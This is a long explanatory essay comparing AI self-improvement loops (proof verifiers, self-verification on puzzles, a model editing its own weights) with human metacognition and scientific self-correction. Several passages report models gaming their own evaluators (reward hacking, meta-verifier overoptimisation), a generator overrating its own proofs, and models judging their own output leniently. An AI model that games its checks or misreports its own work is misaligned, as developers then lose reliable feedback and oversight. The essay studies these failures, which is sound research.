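Formal proof checking gives the strongest guarantee. The model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, note that a proof that passes is certain to be correct. But the guarantee covers only the statement as written in Lean. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about even numbers and mistakenly limits the claim to those above 4 and below 2. No such numbers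 exist, so any claim about them is trivially true, and the checker will accept a proof that doesn't address the original question.

Running code shows what a program does on the inputs someone tries. A function that should return a number's absolute value, but returns its input unchanged, will pass tests on 3 and 7 and fail only on a negative number. The same kind of check works in some parts of mathematics. He and colleagues describe LADDER, in which a program checks a proposed integral by calculating values at several points. They argue that rewards based on such checks stay reliable as models improve, because a compiler doesn't become less accurate when the code gets better. That is true of compilers, but a fixed set of tests can become less adequate if a stronger model finds more ways to pass without doing the task.

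A reference answer shows only whether the final result is right. If you simplify 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, you get 1/4, which is correct even though the method is nonsense. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and approve invalid ones as well. Many proofs also have no final answer to compare with a reference.

Experiments can expose an idea that sounds good but doesn't work. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that creates variants of AI models, tests them and uses the results to choose what to try next. It improved one component of a model by 0.97 points on a benchmark, compared with 0.34 points for a human design. But if a system keeps the best of many variants, part of the gain is probably luck, and one benchmark can't show that the rest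 will carry over to other tasks. People choose the goal in ASI-Evolve, and the experiments don't test whether that goal is worth pursuing.

Retrieved documents can correct a misremembered date or theorem, but they don't help if the source is wrong, and they can cause false alarms. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an AI agent marked a correct proof step as flawed because its web search had returned a different form of the same series expansion. It later dismissed the alarm. Some training methods also use ordinary text as a signal. According to He and colleagues, one called RPT rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of a document. This supplies a huge number of rewards without any labelling, but the model is rewarded for matching the text even when the text is false.

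Human judgement applies to the widest range of tasks. A person can assess whether a story is moving, or whether a Lean statement expresses the intended question, which no proof checker can do. But people get tired, disagree and prefer fluent or lengthy answers, and few can judge work at the limits of a field.

### Learning to judge where no answer key exists

An evaluator can learn from work that experts have marked and then judge work that nobody has marked. For example, it can find a division by zero in a proof without having the solution to the problem. This should work as long as the mistakes in the new work resemble those the evaluator has learned to find.

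DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, applies this idea to proofs in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues trained it as follows:

1. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions and 0 for a fatally flawed one.
2. Reinforcement learning trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. The reward was 1 minus the difference between the predicted score and the expert's.
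3. Mathematicians also graded the verifier's criticisms. These grades trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the problems that the verifier reported were real.
4. The verifier's scores then became the reward for training a proof generator.
5. The improved generator wrote proofs with subtler mistakes. Once labelled, these helped to train a better verifier, and the cycle began again.

Without the third step, a verifier that gave a bad proof a score of 0 would earn full reward even if it had invented the flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The average grade for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the grades, so some of this rise could be overoptimisation.

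*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in OSVerify, a system in which one agent flags possible errors and another checks them. This makes sense because confirming a specific flaw is usually easier than finding one.

The generator was too generous to itself. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the separate verifier could easily find flaws. They then trained it to assess itself accurately, with the reward

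0.76 · (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 · (accuracy of the model's own score) · (meta-verifier's grade for its self-criticism).

The table shows the highest reward available in each case.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model gets more reward for admitting that a proof failed than for falsely claiming success, but much less than for writing a correct proof. It therefore has no incentive to make mistakes just to criticise them, as it might if developers gave extra reward for corrections.

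As the proofs became harder to mark, Shao and colleagues automated the labels. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked each reported flaw several times. If these checks confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If they confirmed no flaws, the proof was labelled correct. The program discarded unclear cases or passed them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all human ones. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but give no figure.

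Repeated checking is very effective against flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has an independent 20% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that 64 analyses all miss it is less than one in a million. But if the verifier never detects some kind of flaw, 64 analyses are no better than one. The process would label the flawed proof correct, and training on that label would reinforce the verifier's error.

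### Who checked the proofs?

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each of them 64 times. It then revised the best ones in light of the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians marked the highest-scoring proofs:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
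| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. These results are strong evidence that the method works on competition problems, because people marked the proofs. But Shao and colleagues don't name the markers, and on another benchmark their own experts did the marking, while the other models' results came from an earlier paper.

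DeepSeek's claim that DeepSeekMath-V2 writes better proofs than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is much weaker. The marks came from DeepSeek's own final verifier, and the generator had been trained to satisfy verifiers of this kind. The evidence that proofs improve over several rounds of revision comes from the same verifier.

Aletheia, a 2026 system built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, applies a similar loop to research mathematics. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a researcher poses a problem in ordinary language, the model drafts a solution, a verifier examines the draft, and a reviser changes it. The process then repeats. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia, without human collaboration, solved four problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also reports that the system solved six of the ten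 problems in FirstProof, a set of research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. Aletheia's proofs can be compared with those solutions, but the paper reports the results second-hand, so they are weaker evidence than a direct account of who marked each proof.

The proof that caused the false alarm about a series expansion also came from Aletheia. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* compares it with another Aletheia proof that was invalid, though Aletheia's verifier had presumably accepted it. The outside checking agent failed to validate the correct proof in three attempts, and the researchers then had to supply an unstated assumption and a sketch of the known solution. An evaluator can therefore hinder a loop by rejecting correct work as well as by accepting mistakes.

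Approving a false result can do more harm when several agents share their results, because every agent may build on it. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes Danus, in which agents working in parallel add facts to a shared collection after a language model has reviewed each fact. The paper distinguishes this review from formal proof checking.

### Can an easy-to-check task replace outside labels?

He and colleagues tested whether a model can supply its own reward if the task is easy to check. They used Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 46 from 3, 7 and 25 by calculating 25 + 3 × 7. Finding the right combination takes some searching, but checking it takes only a little arithmetic.

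Researchers trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles. They compared three sources of reward: the model's own judgment of whether each solution was right, the average log-probability of each solution (a measure of the model's confidence), and correct labels. Both models were more accurate on new puzzles when trained with their own judgments than when rewarded for confidence.

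Around step 200, the model seemed to start exploiting its own evaluator. The evaluator's accuracy fell, then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. He and colleagues conclude that self-verification resists reward hacking. The recovery is weak evidence for this, because even an evaluator that approves everything becomes more accurate as the solutions improve. The steady rise in solved puzzles is better evidence that the verdicts were useful.

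The comparison also somewhat favors self-verification. Average log-probability is one of the rewards that lead to repetitive text, and He and colleagues left out majority voting, which had lasted longer in their other experiments.

They class this signal as external, although the model still does the checking and can make mistakes. Countdown suits this kind of checking because the puzzle contains everything needed for an accurate check, and the model can already do most of the arithmetic. The model must also be able to follow the checking instructions. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two verification prompts, whereas the version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%.

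Revision can hurt performance even when answers are easy to check. It made DeepSeek-R1 much worse at the very similar Game of 24. For such tasks, a developer could have a program do the arithmetic, which would be cheaper and more accurate. The experiment matters more for tasks where the question clearly states what a good answer must satisfy, but no program can check whether an answer satisfies it.

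### A model that edited its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and had it write code to change them. They blocked the gradient calculations that normal training uses. In each session, the model could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit.

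The model received correct answers to its practice problems, as well as marks for its own attempts, so the loop was not closed. The model had no access to the 490 mathematics problems in the final test.

In the first version of the experiment, the model alone decided whether to keep its edit. It noticed that it was usually right when it finished an answer, but often ran out of tokens first. It therefore compared its hidden states, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer, in 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers. The difference between the two averages gave a direction u, and the model changed two matrices in layer 8 by

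W ← W − 0.05 · u uᵀ W,

which reduces what they contribute along that direction by 5%. Accuracy on the final test rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The gain of 1.1 points was statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.038).

The second version added an outside check. Before the model decided, the researchers' program tested its edit on 256 practice problems that it could not read, and showed it the result. Three of eight sessions ended without an edit. The other five went as follows:

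| Session | Change in the outside check (points) | Model's decision | Change in the final test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 | Submit | +0.5 |
| 2 | +6.6 | Submit | +4.0 |
| 5 | +0.2 | Withdraw | Not tested |
| 6 | +0.2 | Withdraw | Not tested |
| 8 | +2.5 | Submit | +6.6 |

The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% by adding 0.5 to a setting called the time-step bias in 48 of the model's layers. The model's generated explanation is that this makes those layers forget earlier text faster, so long reasoning is less likely to get stuck.

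The edit seems to have helped the model finish more answers rather than reason better. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. The share of correct answers divided by the share that finished was about 86% both before and after the edit. The gain is still useful, but it mostly comes from ability the model already had.

It would also be wrong to credit the outside check with the difference between 1.1 and 6.6 points, because rejecting bad edits doesn't make good ones better. In the second version, the model could also compare up to four edits at once, had half an hour longer and was told to test the parts of an edit separately. The 6.6 is the best result from eight sessions, whereas the first version had only two complete sessions, one of which ended in a withdrawal. The check did lead the model to drop two edits that seemed to do nothing, but the researchers didn't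 test those edits further, so nobody knows whether dropping them was right.

The experiment by Fan and colleagues doesn't show that improvements build on each other, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. They emphasise that the model in use only got better over the eight sessions, but this depended on the order of the edits. In the opposite order, the same three edits would have raised accuracy to 63.8% at first and then lowered it twice.

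Other parts of the study show how badly chosen tests can mislead a model. The 9-billion-parameter version tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't show whether an edit made it worse. It submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy on 200 new problems from 47.5% to zero.

In another experiment, the researchers copied the 27-billion-parameter model and filled part of one matrix with random noise, after which the copy could not solve anything. The original model found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, but it also altered 19 undamaged matrices. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of new problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Changing only the damaged matrix would have raised the figure to 55.0%. The model had compared its repair with a copy that solved nothing, so even a poor repair looked successful.

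The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from an automated newsroom, had found no independent replication as of 26 November. Fan and colleagues themselves recommend that a person approve every model made by another model.

### Limiting the damage when signals are weak

Developers often have only a few correct answers or an evaluator of doubtful quality. Several design choices can limit the resulting damage, but most work by slowing the loop, which also slows any real improvement.

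A held-out test is the most valuable outside information because it can show whether the loop is helping at all. It requires correct answers that the developer never uses for training. Small tests are imprecise: the outside check by Fan and colleagues used 256 problems and usually had a standard error of 1.2 points, so a one-point gain could easily have been chance. Halving that error would take about four times as many problems. A developer who uses the same test to choose among many versions will favour those that scored well by chance, so the final version needs a fresh test.

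A separate evaluator helps if it catches mistakes that the generator misses, as DeepSeek's verifier did. However, it requires training and running a second model, and the two models may still make the same mistakes. Freezing the evaluator stops it from becoming more lenient, but it may fall behind the generator, as the original model's labels did in the experiments by Wilson and colleagues. Slowly updated copies are a compromise, and they have made voting rewards more stable in fairly short runs.

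The evidence for the KL penalty is weaker. He and colleagues found that adjusting the penalty changed when majority voting collapsed but did not reliably prevent the collapse. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. A strong penalty also limits good changes.

Running only a few rounds sacrifices little when most of the benefit comes early, as in the puzzle experiments by Qi and colleagues. Using few problems can also help, as He and colleagues found with majority voting. But a developer who stops after a fixed number of rounds may miss later gains, and a model trained on few problems may not learn much that applies elsewhere.

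A stopping rule can adapt to the run, as long as it doesn't rely on the reward, which may keep rising after accuracy falls. The safest rule is to stop when accuracy on held-out problems stops improving and return to the best saved version. Random variation can trigger this rule too early, so it makes sense to wait for a second poor result. Wang and colleagues' measure of how much the new text adds needs no labels, but far less evidence supports it.

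Shumailov and colleagues found that keeping some real data in the training set reduces the damage from repeated training. However, the developer has to store that data and spend computation on it in every round, and the data won't correct new mistakes.

Allowing a round to end with no change also helps. DeepSeek's labelling process could discard a proof when its evidence was unclear, and Qwen3.5-27B could withdraw an edit. This loses some useful examples and real improvements, but it avoids training on something from every round regardless of quality. A developer with a small supply of correct answers could set some aside for testing and save the rest for the last round of training, where Qi and colleagues found they helped most.

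## How does human inquiry use feedback?

People also have to correct themselves without an answer key. A student studying alone doesn't find out how well they have learned the material until the exam, and nobody has the answers to the open questions of science. Psychologists have measured how well individuals do this, and philosophers have argued about why groups might do better.

### Monitoring and control

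In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) describe human learning as a feedback loop between two levels. The object level does the mental work, such as memorising a word, and the meta-level keeps a model of how that work is going. Monitoring gives the meta-level information about the object level, and control changes what the object level does. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking. Control depends on monitoring because someone who only speaks learns nothing about the other end.

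*Metacognitive aspects of memory* (2007) gives the example of a student preparing for an exam, who reads, draws connections and memorises while monitoring and adjusting this work. On Nelson and Narens's account, the student decides how well to know each item, then keeps studying until they judge that they have reached that level. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes an older version of the same idea, in which people compare the current state with the goal, act to reduce the difference, and compare again.

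A student who studies until they feel ready uses the same kind of feedback loop as a thermostat, and will stop too early if they overestimate their progress. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which college students had unlimited time to study each item and were told to continue until they were sure they would remember it. The students later recalled only 49% of the items. They studied each item only once, so the result doesn't show how people do over several rounds of revision.

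People judge how well they will remember a fact less accurately right after reading it. One likely reason is that the fact is still in short-term memory, and recalling it easily then doesn't predict much about whether they will remember it a week later. Nelson and Narens had early evidence that people judge more accurately after a short delay, when they have to retrieve the fact from long-term memory. In a later experiment on reading, students who waited before writing keywords for each text judged their understanding more accurately, made better choices about what to study again, and scored higher on the final test.

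Seeing an earlier answer also affects language models. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then let it change its answer, usually after showing it advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when "xx" replaced it.

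A model checking its own answer resembles a student testing their memory only in part. A delay helps the student because trying to remember a fact reveals whether they still know it. When the model's earlier answer is hidden, the model computes a new one from the same weights, with some randomness, so a change may be due to chance. Nelson and Narens also require a meta-level that models the object level. Giving a language model a second prompt and calling the result "metacognition" doesn't show that the model has such a meta-level.

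### When feedback makes people worse

People can also learn how they are doing from someone else. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, combined 607 measured effects of such feedback, covering 23,663 observations. It found that feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with feedback did better than about 66% of people without it.

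But more than a third of the effects were negative, and neither sampling error nor the difference between good and bad news could explain this. In a shorter article, Kluger and DeNisi write that they found no evidence that telling people about success had a different average effect from telling them about failure.

One explanation for why some feedback helps more than other feedback is that it redirects attention. Feedback can direct people to the details of a task, to how hard they are trying, or to themselves, and on this account it helps less the closer attention gets to the self. A pianist who hears that her left hand comes in late in bar 12 knows what to practise, but if she hears that she played worst in the class, she may spend the next attempt worrying about her talent.

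*The Power of Feedback*, a 2007 review by John Hattie and Helen Timperley, lists figures from Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis that fit this account. The average effect size was 0.47 when feedback posed little threat to self-esteem, but only 0.08 when the threat was large. However, Kluger and DeNisi tested their theory on the same studies that had prompted it, and they called the theory preliminary.

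Language models can also get worse after feedback, as many did when Zhang had them revise their answers, but this is a different phenomenon. The models had only their own assessments to work from, while the people in the meta-analysis received feedback from someone else, and nothing in Zhang's results suggests that threatened self-esteem was involved.

Suppose a model is 75% confident in one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 56%. If the adviser agrees, it should rise to 88%. Compared with this rule, the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, gave much more weight to disagreement than to agreement. Those models are now old. Kluger and DeNisi's result for people doesn't conflict with this finding, because they measured performance instead of confidence.

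### Looking for evidence against a guess

How much people learn from feedback also depends on what they ask. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted.

The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A student who suspected "numbers increasing by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fitted, as it would under either rule. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have been more useful, because it fits the real rule but not the student's guess, so hearing that it fitted would have refuted the guess.

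In Wason's experiment, only six students announced the right rule at their first attempt. They had tried eight sets on average, compared with 3.7 for those whose first announcement was wrong. For each set that fitted their stated ideas, the six had tried an average of 1.79 that contradicted them, compared with 0.24 for those who began with a wrong rule. After hearing that a rule was wrong, students still chose a next set that fitted it in 16 of 31 cases. Three students announced the same wrong rule again in different words.

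Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing cases that fit your guess isn't always a mistake. Suppose the real rule is "increasing even numbers" and your guess is "increasing numbers". The set 1, 5, 9 fits your guess but not the rule, so the answer "no" refutes your guess. Wason's students needed to test sets that didn't fit their guesses because his rule was broader than their guesses usually were.

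In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave similar number puzzles to eight models, running three Qwen3 models both with and without reasoning, for eleven setups in total. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that more often tested sets of numbers that didn't fit their guesses tended to find more rules.

Two kinds of prompt, both adapted from experiments on people, encouraged the models to consider alternatives to their guesses. With the first, the models had to give a set that was opposite to the last in some respect. With the second, they had to give two rules, one for the sets that fitted and one for everything else. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, but these figures match the averages for only the six models that reasoned before answering. For the other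 five, the first prompt raised the average from 19% to 25% and the second lowered it to 13%.

Seeking contrary evidence doesn't fully explain success. When Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of contradictory to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapted Wason's task to use categories instead of numbers, because the original is very likely in models' training data. If the rule was "animals" and a model was shown three vertebrates, it had to try something like three insects to learn that the rule was broader than vertebrates. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75 of 100 games, and it expected 27% of its tests to fit its guess. Models without extended reasoning solved at most 41% of games and expected between 66% and 82% of their tests to fit.

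The similarity is substantive here because people and models did much the same task, and those who looked for contrary evidence tended to do better. But in every version, the answers came from a source that had the rule. Wason gave them in his experiment, and in *FALSIFYBENCH* they came from another copy of the model with the rule in its prompt. A model in a closed loop could also look for counterexamples, but it would have to decide for itself whether each one was a real counterexample.

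### Judging your own argument as someone else's

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tricked people into judging their own arguments. Participants solved five logic problems and explained each answer. They then saw each problem again, with an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and could change their own answer. For one problem, the explanation was actually their own, and the screen showed a different answer in place of the one they had given.

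Among people who missed the swap, 56% rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58% in the second. They were also fairly discerning, rejecting 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones in the first experiment. In the second experiment, participants also had to justify a quick first answer before the swap. At that stage they changed 17% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones, so explaining their answers hardly helped them spot mistakes.

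The trick made people think both that the argument was someone else's and that they themselves had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues accept that disagreement may be the more general explanation, since people examine an argument more closely when they reject its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a test in which people judged equally strong arguments much the same whether or not they trusted the source. This makes it more plausible that disagreement matters more than authorship, although judging an argument from a distrusted stranger is different from judging one's own.

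The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The analysis excluded about half the participants because they said they had noticed the swap, although they had been right more often than the rest. Accuracy among the others rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment, but anyone who had been wrong saw the right answer presented as their own. By the break-even formula for revision, a group with the same rejection rates would have lost accuracy if it had started above about 62%.

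Models also judge text more leniently when it appears to be their own. The blind spot measured in *Self-Correction Bench* was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated code and other actions more favourably when they appeared in the model's own turn of a conversation. In one test, the AUROC for telling working code from faulty code was 0.99 when the code appeared in a new conversation, but 0.89 when the model rated it in the response that produced it.

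Telling the models that they had written the code did not have this effect by itself, although authorship labels did change scores in the story experiment by Chae and colleagues. There is little reason to assume that the similar outcomes in people and models have similar causes, since people in the swap experiment responded to what they believed about an argument, while these models responded largely to where a text appeared in the conversation.

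Trouche and colleagues suggest that lazy arguments may be sensible in a discussion, because you can open with a weak argument and let the other person find its flaws instead of trying to anticipate every objection yourself. Someone reasoning alone has no one else to find those flaws.

### Why many critics might do better than one

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce considered how people settle their doubts. They can cling to what they already think, accept what an authority tells them, or adopt whatever seems reasonable. Peirce thought that none of these methods would last, and preferred science because it settles doubts by something independent of anyone's opinion. A closed loop resembles the third method because it judges outputs by how plausible the model rates them.

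In 1898, Peirce claimed that inquiry of any kind corrects itself if people carry it far enough. Sampling illustrates his claim. If 60% of the beans in a bag are white, a handful of ten may give a very misleading estimate, but further handfuls will tend to correct it. The standard error is about 15 percentage points with ten beans and 1.5 with 1,000.

This works only if the person counting can recognise a white bean. If she mistakes some yellow beans for white, more counting will make her more certain of the wrong figure, just as stronger feedback will hold a room closer to the wrong temperature if the thermometer is faulty. Another objection, raised by the philosopher Larry Laudan in 1973, is that a test may show that a theory is wrong without suggesting a better one, so Peirce's argument about sampling doesn't show that science as a whole moves towards the truth.

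Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that scientists should propose bold conjectures and try to refute them. Seeing many white swans can't prove that all swans are white, because the next may be black, but seeing one black swan refutes the claim. A theory that survives serious attempts to refute it deserves some respect, though it may still fail the next test.

A failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is wrong. Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers kept the theory by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, some proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's motion. Popper would allow both proposals, because observation could test them. He objected to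 changes that protect a theory from any further test.

Helen Longino explained in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) why scientists need critics who don't share their assumptions. Observations support a theory only in combination with background assumptions, and people who all share an assumption rarely notice it. One of her examples is chipped stones from early human sites. Researchers who assumed that hunting by men drove human evolution took the stones for hunting tools. Others, who started from the importance of women's gathering, took them for tools for preparing plants. It took critics with different assumptions to show how much the first group had taken for granted.

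She argues that, besides diversity, a community needs public places for criticism, a willingness to respond to it, shared standards, and enough equality for people to judge an argument on its merits. Even then, critics from different backgrounds may make the same mistake, as the judges from five developers often did in the study by Pombal and colleagues.

### What makes a test severe

Criticism is more useful when it would have found a mistake if there were one. The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes this the central requirement of evidence in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996). A claim passes a severe test if the results agree with it and the test would probably have produced results that fit the claim less well if it were false.

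The supposed discovery of N-rays rested on a test that lacked severity. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced this new kind of radiation, which he detected by small changes in the brightness of a faint light. Dozens of scientists reported seeing the effect. In 1904, the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed a prism that the measurement depended on. The readings did not change, which meant the procedure would have "confirmed" N-rays whether or not they existed.

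Suppose 700 of 1,000 claims are right, and a checker passes 90% of the right ones. How likely a passing claim is to be right then depends on how many of the 300 wrong claims also pass.

| Wrong claims that pass | Right claims passed | Wrong claims passed | Chance that a passed claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 630 | 60 | 91% |
| 80% | 630 | 240 | 72% |

The second checker, the Gemma 3 4B evaluator in the study by Qi and colleagues, helps very little. It passed 52% of correct solutions and 42% of wrong ones. If 70% of the solutions are again correct to begin with, one that it approves has only a 74% chance of being correct.

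A second check by the better checker would raise the figure from 91% to 98% if its errors were independent of those in the first. If the checker made the same mistakes every time, the figure would stay at 91% no matter how many checks it ran.

The percentages in the last column also depend on how many of the claims are right. If only 100 of the 1,000 were right, the better checker would pass 90 right claims and 180 wrong ones, so a passed claim would have a 33% chance of being right. Mayo measures severity by how well the test could have exposed a particular error, rather than by the probability that the claim is true. Severity therefore depends on the test procedure and doesn't change with the number of other claims that are right.

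### How well does science correct itself?

Several large projects have repeated published experiments to see whether the results hold up.

| Project | Original findings | Share that replicated | Size of the repeated effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) | 97 | 36% | About half the original |
| Experimental economics (Colin Camerer and colleagues, 2016) | 18 | 61% | About two thirds |
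| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer and colleagues, 2018) | 21 | 62% | About half |

In these shares, a finding counts as replicated if the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. A failed replication doesn't prove the original finding was false. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2016 that some of the psychology replications differed too much from the original studies, and that chance alone would make some fail.

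The smaller effects are easier to explain, because journals have mostly published significant results. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and estimates of it have a standard error of 0.15. A positive estimate must then be at least about 0.29 to be significant, and the estimates that reach this level average 0.39, almost twice the true effect. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers creates the same problem.

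Scientists can also make their own tests less severe without noticing. A standard significance test should find an effect about 5% of the time when none exists. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2011) simulated researchers who took four common liberties, such as choosing between two outcome measures or adding participants after seeing the results. Taking all four raised that rate to 61%. If half of all tested effects are real and the test detects 80% of the real ones, the chance that a significant result is real falls from 94% to 57%.

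In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* (2012), John Ioannidis concluded that science corrects an error only if someone repeats the work, does it well and reports the result fairly. If nobody repeats the work, a false finding remains unchallenged. If the people who repeat it share the original bias, they may confirm the false finding and make it look stronger. He suggested that such false findings might make up most of the evidence in some fields.

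That suggestion is an estimate, but the record supports his main argument. Researchers did find the problems in psychology, so science can correct itself, but they had to organise and fund the checks deliberately, often many years after publication. Much of the relevant knowledge may already have been available. When Camerer and colleagues asked other researchers to bet on which of the 21 social-science findings would replicate, the bets predicted the results quite well.

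### Correcting the action or the goal

The organisational theorist Chris Argyris distinguished two kinds of correction. Single-loop learning changes an action to meet a goal, like a thermostat that turns on the heat when the temperature falls below its setting. Double-loop learning also questions the goal, which in this example would mean checking whether the setting itself is right.

In a 1977 article, Argyris described a company that lost more than $100 million on a failing product. At least five employees had recognised the failure six years before the company stopped making the product. The company could correct problems in producing and selling it, but employees found it hard to tell senior managers that the company should abandon it.

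Science needs both single-loop learning, such as repeating a doubtful experiment with more participants, and double-loop learning, such as asking why journals favour positive results and changing what they accept. Some journals now offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers approve a study's plan before anyone knows the result. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of ordinary psychology articles but only 44% of Registered Reports. Authors may choose Registered Reports for riskier ideas, which could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.

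A self-rewarding model also changes its standard, because each update can alter how it judges. This resembles double-loop learning only superficially, since the standard shifts as a side effect of training and nobody has given a reason for the change. A system that could choose its own goal might choose one that is easy to meet, as Samuel's checkers program could have done by giving every position the same score. Scientists can also be tempted to choose an easy standard, but they have to defend a new standard to people who can object.

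### How the two kinds of loop compare

| | Scientific community | Closed loop in one model |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of critics | Rivals have reasons to find mistakes, but often share methods and incentives | The same model writes and judges |
| Contact with the world | Observations and experiments | None after earlier training |
| Freedom to revise the standard | People can argue for new methods and goals | Judgements may shift, but developers set the task |
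| Speed | Replication can take years | One round can produce thousands of judgements |
| Memory | A public record of claims and reasons | Changed weights, with no record of why they changed |

Independent critics and tests against the world provide different kinds of feedback. Many scientists reported N-rays, but they all relied on the same unreliable method of observation, and a visitor exposed the mistake with a better test. A lone researcher with a good instrument may therefore learn more than a large group without one. But someone still has to choose the right instrument and interpret its readings, and critics with different assumptions help with both.

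The closed loop's clearest advantage is speed. A project to repeat important cancer biology experiments ran from 2013 to 2021 and completed only 50 of the 193 it had planned, partly because the original papers left out necessary details. A model can revise, judge and retrain many times in a tiny fraction of that time. But a fast loop also repeats a shared mistake before anyone has examined it, whereas slow publication gives critics time to respond.

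Feedback does not reliably remove mistakes from either science or AI models. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) found that after a finding failed to replicate, only 12% of later citations mentioned the failure. Davidson and colleagues taught models a new answer to an old question, but the models went on accepting the old one. A scientist can at least look up the failed replication and the reasons for doubting the original result, while a developer will find no such explanation in a model's weights.
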